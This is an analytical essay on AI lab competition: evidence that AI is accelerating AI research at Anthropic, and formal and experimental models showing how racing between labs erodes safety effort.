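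METR based the public part of its case on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

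Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation is some evidence about leads, since Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things that would help its rivals catch up.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research plausibly explains the increase. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*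 (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended filing of November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. Its statement is therefore partly a forecast, made while the company was selling shares.

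Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

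If she is right, researchers who work ten times as fast improve their models only twice as fast. A rival whose AI was somewhat worse at research would therefore fall behind by less than the tenfold figure suggests.

METR's findings also don't show that Anthropic is pulling away, because the other labs may have sped up too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, and that recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry. The speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. That could mean the other labs sped up less, but METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models. Later in November, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were tied on Epoch's index.

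Labs with equally capable public models could still differ in the capability of their unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing one jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. No outsider has published a similar comparison across several labs.

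### What could keep the leader within reach

Experts disagree about how far AI can automate and accelerate AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers expect fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others see only a mundane extension of existing software tools. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI is speeding up the company's work but that full recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

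Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They use elasticities, which measure how much an output changes, in percent, when an input rises by 1 percent. Let *x* be the effect of better algorithms on a model's capability, and *y* the effect of capability on the speed at which a lab finds further improvements. Better algorithms also affect that speed directly, through *z*, because each discovery changes how hard the next one is. Progress accelerates by itself if

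*z* + *xy* > 1.

With invented values of *z* = 0.4, *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.8, the total is 0.8, so growth slows unless the lab keeps adding people and compute. If *y* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *z* alone is well below 1, which is why those industries need more and more research to keep growing at the same rate.

By their rough calibration, acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each additional point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the effect has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At 9 percent, research productivity doubles after about eight points of progress, compared with about five at 15 percent. By this estimate, AI labs were not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration in September, but the effect was getting stronger. The paper came out before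 METR's assessment.

Bottlenecks could weaken the feedback. Suppose training a model consists of two processes, each of which takes half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the lab would still need half the compute it used before. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could help with the other half. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) says that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong such bottlenecks are.

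Economists have studied compute for experiments more closely than any other bottleneck in AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labor can replace compute. In one version of the model it can, so a lab with millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress with the chips it already has. In another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labor can't replace compute, and most of those researchers would be waiting for chips. The data don't settle which version is right. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who wrote the September paper said they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Lorica reports that METR's team at Anthropic also found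 no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

A shortage of compute would make a sudden takeoff less likely, but the labs would still be unequal. The lab with the most chips could run the most experiments, so its lead would depend more on money and suppliers than on how clever its AI was.

AI may also help less with inventing new methods than with refining known ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it might speed up research most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run more efficiently, and less where it takes many, such as changing a model's basic design. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't settle whether this is true. A lab may be able to improve known methods very quickly with AI and still depend on people for major new ideas, which could come from any lab.

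The record so far also favors the followers. OpenAI had the longest time horizons with GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Then in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a lead of that size takes less than four months to make up. But most of this record comes from before AI did much of the research, so we can't use it to predict whether overtaking will remain as easy.

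Whether a lead lasts also depends on how much labs learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models labs whose improvements partly spread to rivals. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two labs leads to another 0.8 units there in the next cycle and 0.3 at its rival. Without the spread between labs, each lab's gains would fade away. But if both labs improve by one unit, each gains 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 units in the next cycle, so both accelerate and neither leaves the other behind.

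In Burtsev's scenario of closed labs, one lab starts with a stronger feedback loop than the others and little knowledge passes between them, so the gap between them widens. But the first lab to reach superintelligence takes 16.5 years, compared with 12.6 years in the open scenario, even though the open labs put in less effort. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, and the dates are not forecasts. Still, the model shows that a lab that shuts out its rivals may get further ahead of them yet progress more slowly, because it learns less from them.

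Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that its effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations change. A hospital or a bank needs time to change how it works, however good the newest model is. If a lab is three months ahead and its customers need two years to adopt what it sells, rivals will have comparable models long before the lab has collected most of the gains.

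This is a strong reply to the idea that a brief lead would win the whole economy. It is weaker against recursive self-improvement, because a lab can use a new model for its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could get rapidly better at improving AI while its broader usefulness grows more slowly. A lab could then build a large technical lead before the effects were obvious in the economy.

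### How to tell whether leads are growing

The most direct measure of a lead is how long the second lab takes to reach a given level of capability after the first. Among the top three American labs, this gap was about five weeks in February 2026. If it rose past six months and stayed there through several generations of models, that would be good evidence of a growing lead. The gap has to be measured in months rather than points on an index, because a lead that stays constant in months grows in points when all the labs speed up.

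A lasting lead would also look more likely if the same lab came first in every generation, on private tests of many kinds of work as well as on coding. It would look less likely if the top lab changed often or a new entrant reached the frontier within a year or two. It would also look less likely if the lag between American and Chinese models did not grow after the new defenses against distillation, since that would mean capabilities were spreading by other routes.

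Public scores won't show how far ahead the leader is if it keeps its best models for itself. Evaluators would need to compare unreleased models at several labs and measure how much each new model speeds up work on its successor. If that effect were growing at only one lab, the lead could be about to widen even while the public models were tied. Burtsev also lists the transfer of improvements between labs as something to measure. In his model, strong transfer spreads the gains among the labs, but the gaps between them can grow if transfer is weak.

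Financial evidence of a lasting lead is harder to interpret. If one lab's share of the industry's compute kept rising, and it could raise prices without losing customers, rivals would have fewer and fewer resources for catching up. A rising share of revenue would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI once had the largest share and lost it.

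## Why do models of the race predict less safety?

Most formal models of the race predict that competing labs will take less care than they would if they decided together, because each lab bears the full disadvantage of its own delay but shares the added safety with the others. The models differ on how large this effect is and on whether more rivals, better information or a worse potential catastrophe would strengthen it.

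### How a runner-up limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

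A team gets 1 if its AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, but when *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. In that case, two teams that avoid disaster are competing for a fixed prize.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by going below *s* − *D*, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The most it can get by winning is therefore just under *s* − *D*. If it accepts defeat instead, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. Undercutting pays if

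*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > *D*/*e*.

When the lead *D* is less than *e*, the leader can't be safer than *D*/*e* without losing the race, and it has no reason to be less safe, since it already wins at that level. It therefore chooses exactly *D*/*e*, and disaster has probability 1 − *D*/*e*. With a larger lead, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

If *D* = 0.2, *e* = 1 and the leader were completely safe, the runner-up would cut its own safety to just under 0.8, because it would prefer a 0.8 chance of success to certain defeat. The leader would respond with a small cut of its own, and the two would continue in turn until the leader's safety reached 0.2 and the runner-up's reached zero. The probability of disaster would then be 80 percent.

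With *e* = 0.5, the cuts to safety stop sooner. Once the leader has cut its safety to 0.4, the runner-up can win with safety 0.2, which is worth 0.2, or lose and get half the value of the leader's 0.4 chance of success, which is also 0.2. The runner-up gains nothing by cutting further, so the leader can stay at 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60 percent. At *e* = 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe.

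Diffusion affects both numbers in this formula. If late arrivals still get a working system, as Suleyman argues, then *e* is low, which makes the race safer. But diffusion also brings the runner-up closer to the leader, which lowers *D* and makes the race more dangerous. If *D* and *e* both fall by half, the leader's safety doesn't change.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams makes it more likely that someone is close behind the leader. Armstrong and his coauthors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit μ. A high μ means capability matters much more than corner-cutting. The average gap between the top two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ is 0.6 and *e* is 1, the gap averages 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five, so the average risk of disaster rises from 80 to 90 percent.

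The one exception is that adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The paper's more surprising result is about information. For two teams and μ = 1.5, its formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
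|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safest when they don't know anyone's ability, including their own. A team in that position has an even chance of winning and can improve it only slightly by cutting safety. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety. If two teams learn that they are almost equally able, each knows that a small cut could decide the race.

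That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for races in which a small advantage only improves the odds of winning. They find races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. In their model, information can also make a race safer, because rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less. Real races between labs surely involve some luck, so the 2013 result is a weak argument for secrecy.

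### Gan's price for one more month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also models a race in which a head start improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much of the labs' speed comes from fighting over a prize and how much from ignoring the danger they impose on one another. Only the fight over the prize is zero-sum, so his answer is directly relevant to whether the race would be safe without that fight.

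The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest is used to serve customers. Faster capability research leaves safety researchers less time to learn how to control each new level of capability before it arrives. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain.

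If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3*B*. With three labs, the industry's total value is 6*B*, so the prize's share of it, *p*, is 0.5.

A logit contest decides who wins the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(*k*), where *k* is the contest's sensitivity to arrival time. Gan uses *k* = 0.075, so a month improves the odds by about 8 percent and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive at the same time wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together. If *k* were zero, all labs would have the same chance regardless of when they arrived, while a very large *k* would mean the first to arrive almost always won.

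Suppose one of three evenly matched labs considers reaching AGI a month later. Discounting later money would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning the prize, which is worth 3*B*, would also fall from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. That would reduce its expected payoff of 2*B* by about 0.05*B*, or 2.5 percent, bringing the total loss to 2.75 percent.

In return, the lab reduces only its own third of the industry's danger. One lab would therefore find a month's delay worthwhile only if the same delay by all three labs would cut the total hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent. Hazard here means danger added up over the whole takeoff period, and at low levels it roughly equals the probability of catastrophe.

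Gan calls this required cut the lab's hurdle. For *N* labs and a monthly discount rate *r*, it is

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*.

With three labs, the 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3, has three parts:

- 0.25 is ordinary discounting, which labs would apply even if they decided together.
- 0.50 comes from the shared hazard. When one lab slows down, the other two become safer as well, and the lab ignores their benefit.
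- 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

If one rule sets the same research share for every lab, they all arrive together and no lab's odds of winning change. The rule also lowers the whole industry's hazard at once. The hurdle is then only 0.25 percent, about one thirty-third of a racing lab's, so labs under a common rule accept far more delay.

### How fast the labs go

The table gives Gan's results. The risk is the probability of a catastrophe during the takeoff period.

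| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

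The common rule nearly stops capability research. The takeoff still ends after 69 months because the labs' compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it is eventually enough to complete the takeoff. It is hard to imagine any industry agreeing to this rule. The version that limits the delay to 12 months is closer to what labs might accept, but it leaves a risk of 47 percent.

More labs make each lab race harder. The hurdle is 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. With each additional lab, a head start can take the prize from one more rival, and each lab controls a smaller share of the industry's danger. With four labs, each lab devotes all its resources to research and safety, leaving nothing for customers. This is one of the model's less realistic results, because Gan leaves out the revenue that labs earn along the way, which real labs need to buy compute.

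In these cases, Gan assumes that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each new lab brings its own hazard instead, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one lab to five in each of his cases.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms mean more danger, but for a different reason. In Gan's model, each lab brings its own compute. In this one, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same industry-wide total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but makes it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Limits on compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous if only a few labs were competing.

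Requiring more safety work reduces risk less than one might expect, because labs use part of the gain to move faster. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4 percent. Making safety research 25 percent more productive has a similar effect. The risk would fall to 63 percent if labs kept their old pace, but they speed up and it ends at 66 percent. Gan therefore expects that the accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September, which covers safety audits but not speed, will do little to slow the labs.

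### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. The labs would then all share the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

The shared-hazard part of the hurdle would disappear too. When one of three labs does more research, it moves both everyone's arrival date and the industry's hazard by a third as much as if all three had done so. The lab therefore weighs the two in the same proportions as the industry would, so its hurdle is only *r*, and the labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule. If the prize were awarded by lottery but findings were kept secret, the hurdle would stay at 3*r*.

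This is the strongest theoretical support for Suleyman's idea that diffusion removes the race to AGI. But the result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. Gan notes that real releases are delayed, that labs keep some of their research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever domestic labs publish. Even a six-month delay would preserve much of the incentive to rush, since in Gan's contest model a head start of that length multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.6.

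In Burtsev's model of self-improving labs, open labs reached superintelligence sooner than closed ones, which seems to conflict with Gan's result. The models differ because Gan's labs choose how much research to do, and those with nothing to gain from arriving first choose to do very little. Real labs probably wouldn't cut back that far, since they also earn money from customers who want better models.

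Slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. Gan holds one of the three labs to a low research share and lets the other two respond:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' share | Risk if one lab does this | Risk if every lab does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A lab that nearly stops capability research achieves about 27 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit on every lab would bring. Most of the danger already came from its rivals, and they slow only from 50 to 35 percent.

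When one lab slows down, its rivals may not follow. In Gan's model with three labs, if one slows slightly, the others also slow slightly when the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab has anyway, and speed up slightly when it is worth less. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so the others don't respond to a small slowdown. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors is more encouraging. According to the University of Chicago's summary (UChicago Harris, 2026), if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

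### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took the 75 percent risk of catastrophe, the 18-month takeoff and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not estimate the risk himself. He based his assumption about how quickly safety research reduces the risk on the group's judgment that strict safety rules could cut the risk to about 40 percent. If safety research did not reduce the risk, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule.

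Gan also assumes the racing speed by supposing that labs put half of their compute into capability research, and then chooses the value of *k* that makes this their best choice. So the model doesn't predict that three labs will finish in 18 months. At the assumed speed, another month of delay would cut the hazard by 8.25 percent. Discounting and the shared hazard explain why labs would pass up a cut of 0.75 percent, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 to the contest.

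Anything else that makes labs hurry would also end up in that remainder. Most obviously, labs may think the risk is lower than 75 percent. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25 percent, another month of delay cuts the hazard by only 1.7 percent, so the contest has to account for only about 1 percent instead of 7.5. If the risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the shared hazard alone would lead labs to spend more than half of their compute on research. Gan notes that the median estimate of catastrophe in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates don't assume a fast takeoff. If the people who run labs hold similar views, they could be moving this fast without competing for a prize.

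Gan's figures for how much the contest matters also depend on the order of his calculation. If he removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If he first removes the shared-hazard part, so that each lab takes full account of the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

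The two results differ because the causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. Gan's average over the two orders attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent. The model thus supports the claim that the zero-sum part of the race matters a great deal, but not that it accounts for nearly all of the danger.

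The model doesn't work for takeoffs that would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no value of *k* then makes a 50 percent research share the labs' best choice. If *k* stays at 0.075, labs facing a 12-month takeoff put 95 percent of their compute into research.

Each lab also chooses its research share only once, so it can't punish a rival for speeding up or reward one for slowing down. This is a large part of why Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

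### When labs can watch and respond

Fudenberg and Koh allow for such responses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms can change their speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond it. A firm's profit grows at a rate *a* as its own AI improves, and falls at a lower rate *b* as its rival's AI improves. Both firms therefore profit when both advance, so the game isn't zero-sum even before counting the danger.

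A firm that slows from full speed to *g* loses 1 − *g* of progress in each period. If its rival keeps racing, the firm gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*a*. If both firms slow down, each gives up (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the danger avoided outweighs the profit growth given up.

In one of their examples, *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *g* is one half. Slowing together then costs 0.5 and slowing alone costs 1. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as a single rate, and what happens depends on where that rate falls:

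- If it is below 0.5, the firms race, because even joint restraint costs more than it saves.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable, as in the stag hunt.
- If it is above 1, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even while its rival raced.

At a rate of 0.9, two level firms each get 0.40 in the model's units if they both slow down and about 0.34 if they both race, but they can still get stuck racing. The range in which this can happen has a width of (1 − *g*)*b*, which is how much each firm's progress hurts the other's profit. Firms whose interests are only partly opposed can therefore get stuck racing, but making their interests less opposed would narrow the range, and it would vanish if neither firm's progress hurt the other.

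Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide what it has built. Suppose outsiders learn of a new model only when the firm releases it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly returns to full speed can then build a lead for the whole lag before its rival responds. At moderate levels of danger, restraint holds only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access like an employee's, could shorten the lag. METR's work inside Anthropic was similar, though Anthropic's redactions limited what rivals could learn from it.

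Information about rivals makes Armstrong's race more dangerous, but it makes restraint easier in the repeated version. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns a rival is close learns only how much it would gain from a small cut in safety. Firms that keep watching each other can each hold back on the condition that the other does too, knowing that the other would notice a breach. Labs choose again with every AI model, so the repeated version seems to describe them better.

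But watching a rival doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a dangerous technology, each of which can stop only permanently. Only further development creates danger, so once both firms stop, they can safely keep profiting from what they already have. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where a firm would gain nothing by continuing alone. If the news travels slowly enough, one possible outcome is that neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

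In an extension of the model, each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With more trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With a great deal of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At middling trust, initial improvements in monitoring can do harm, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision has less to lose by waiting for the rival to stop first. Very fast monitoring removes this problem.

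### Whether a worse catastrophe would stop the race

In the Fudenberg and Koh models, enough danger can make firms stop. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it can't, because every player suffers the catastrophe whether it deploys AGI first or second, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a player's choice between the two.

In a made-up example, an AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, whichever lab deploys it. If it is safe, the first lab to deploy gains 10 and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose 100. The first lab's expected payoff is 5 − 50 = −45 and the other's is −50, so being first is better by 5. If both would lose 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −495 and −500, and being first is still better by 5. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite expecting a loss, and he finds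 that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also argues that smaller disasters would not serve as a warning, because the prize would remain.

The example leaves out the possibility that neither lab deploys, in which case both get zero. Tan omits it deliberately, because he models a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. A model from RAND starts earlier, when two rivals can still choose whether to accelerate. As Tan describes it, joint restraint becomes stable in that model once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two models therefore differ on whether a rival might still hold back, and a lab has Tan's reason to hurry if it is sure its rival will deploy, but not if it thinks the rival might match its restraint.

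Tan also assumes that the second lab gets almost nothing. If it got 8 in the example, being first would be worth only 1. He accepts that the suicide region would disappear if the labs shared enough of the prize or if developers were liable for enough of the damage. Suleyman's claim about late arrivals in effect contradicts Tan's assumption.

The argument also holds only if the risk is the same whichever lab goes first. If a lab's decision to wait gave safety researchers more time and raised the chance of success, the prospect of a worse catastrophe would again be a reason to wait. In Gan's model, slower research has this effect, so the scale of the danger still matters.

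Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors reach a conclusion like Tan's, but only for crowded industries. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when there are few competitors, but above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would explain how the leaders of labs can sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. It also gives those leaders a selfish reason to want rules that bind every lab.

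How soon a developer could win the race can also matter. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, uses an evolutionary model in which developers copy successful strategies instead of calculating their best choice. When one developer could dominate the field soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, and society is worse off. When dominance is far off, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions, so the same safety rules would not suit every race. Imitation may describe companies better than perfect foresight does, but both are assumptions about how labs choose, which is one reason researchers have also had people and AI models play race games.

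## Have labs taken more risk because of their rivals?

Labs have sometimes taken more risk because of their rivals, but the evidence is thinner than theoretical models of the race might suggest. In 2025, people who tested OpenAI's models blamed competition when the time for safety checks shrank from months to days. In most other suspected cases, the evidence is largely timing. Rivalry also can't be the only influence on how careful a lab is, because AI models sold in the same market behave very differently.

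Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers set the rules, although the players have far less at stake than a company does.

### People in a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race game. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development before learning the other's choice. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, while choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each one from then on, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

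Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) list the payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a later study that reused the game. In each round, a player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival also chose Unsafe. A player who chose Safe earned 1 point against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their points, including those from the rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The loser faced no setback and kept the points from the rounds.

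Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher. They pre-registered this prediction, recording it and their planned analysis in advance. But players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent. A separate test of each player's willingness to gamble also did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

The size of the prize may explain why the risk level mattered so little. As in Armstrong's model, the smallest lead wins the whole prize, so taking one small risk is very tempting. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does, finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4 points if there is no setback. The setback risk is about 7 percent with the 60 percent maximum and 10 percent with the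 90 percent maximum, so the player averages 103 or 99 points. But if both players chose Unsafe every time with the 90 percent maximum, they would average about 7 points each.

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The most consistent pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

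The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point slightly the other way. Because the researchers found these patterns after seeing the data, another experiment would need to confirm them.

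The paper recommends reducing competitive pressure, but the experiment never varied that pressure. Every participant had one rival and the same prize, so there is no group without a rival for comparison. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a catastrophe in the race between labs could hurt everyone. People might take more care if their choices could harm someone else, or less if they bore only part of the damage, and this experiment can't show which.

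### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game, and extended it to races with up to five players. People's policies were more diverse, while the models tended toward extreme ones. But two models that chose Unsafe about equally often could still react quite differently to the risk level, a rival's last move or their own place in the race.

The researchers first used 41 short tests to check whether the models understood the game. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Some changed their later choices when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or changed how the models had to give their answers. Neither change altered the game, and a person who understood the rules should not choose differently because the buttons have new names.

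Unsafe choices also did not rise or fall steadily as these races grew from three players to five, although most of the formal models predict more danger with more rivals. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because a player that loses track of the race can't respond properly to having more rivals.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Nobody can rerun a real product launch without the rival to see whether the lab would have taken less risk. The case that competition led a lab to take more risk is stronger if a rival moved first, if the lab then changed a safety practice, and if insiders or documents give competition as the reason.

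OpenAI's testing of its reasoning model o3 in April 2025 comes closest to meeting all these conditions. For the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Criddle (2025) spoke to eight people familiar with the company's testing process. They said staff and outside testers now had days to check a model, instead of the months they once had. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, but some of o3's testers got less than a week. The sources blamed competitive pressure, and Criddle named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals.

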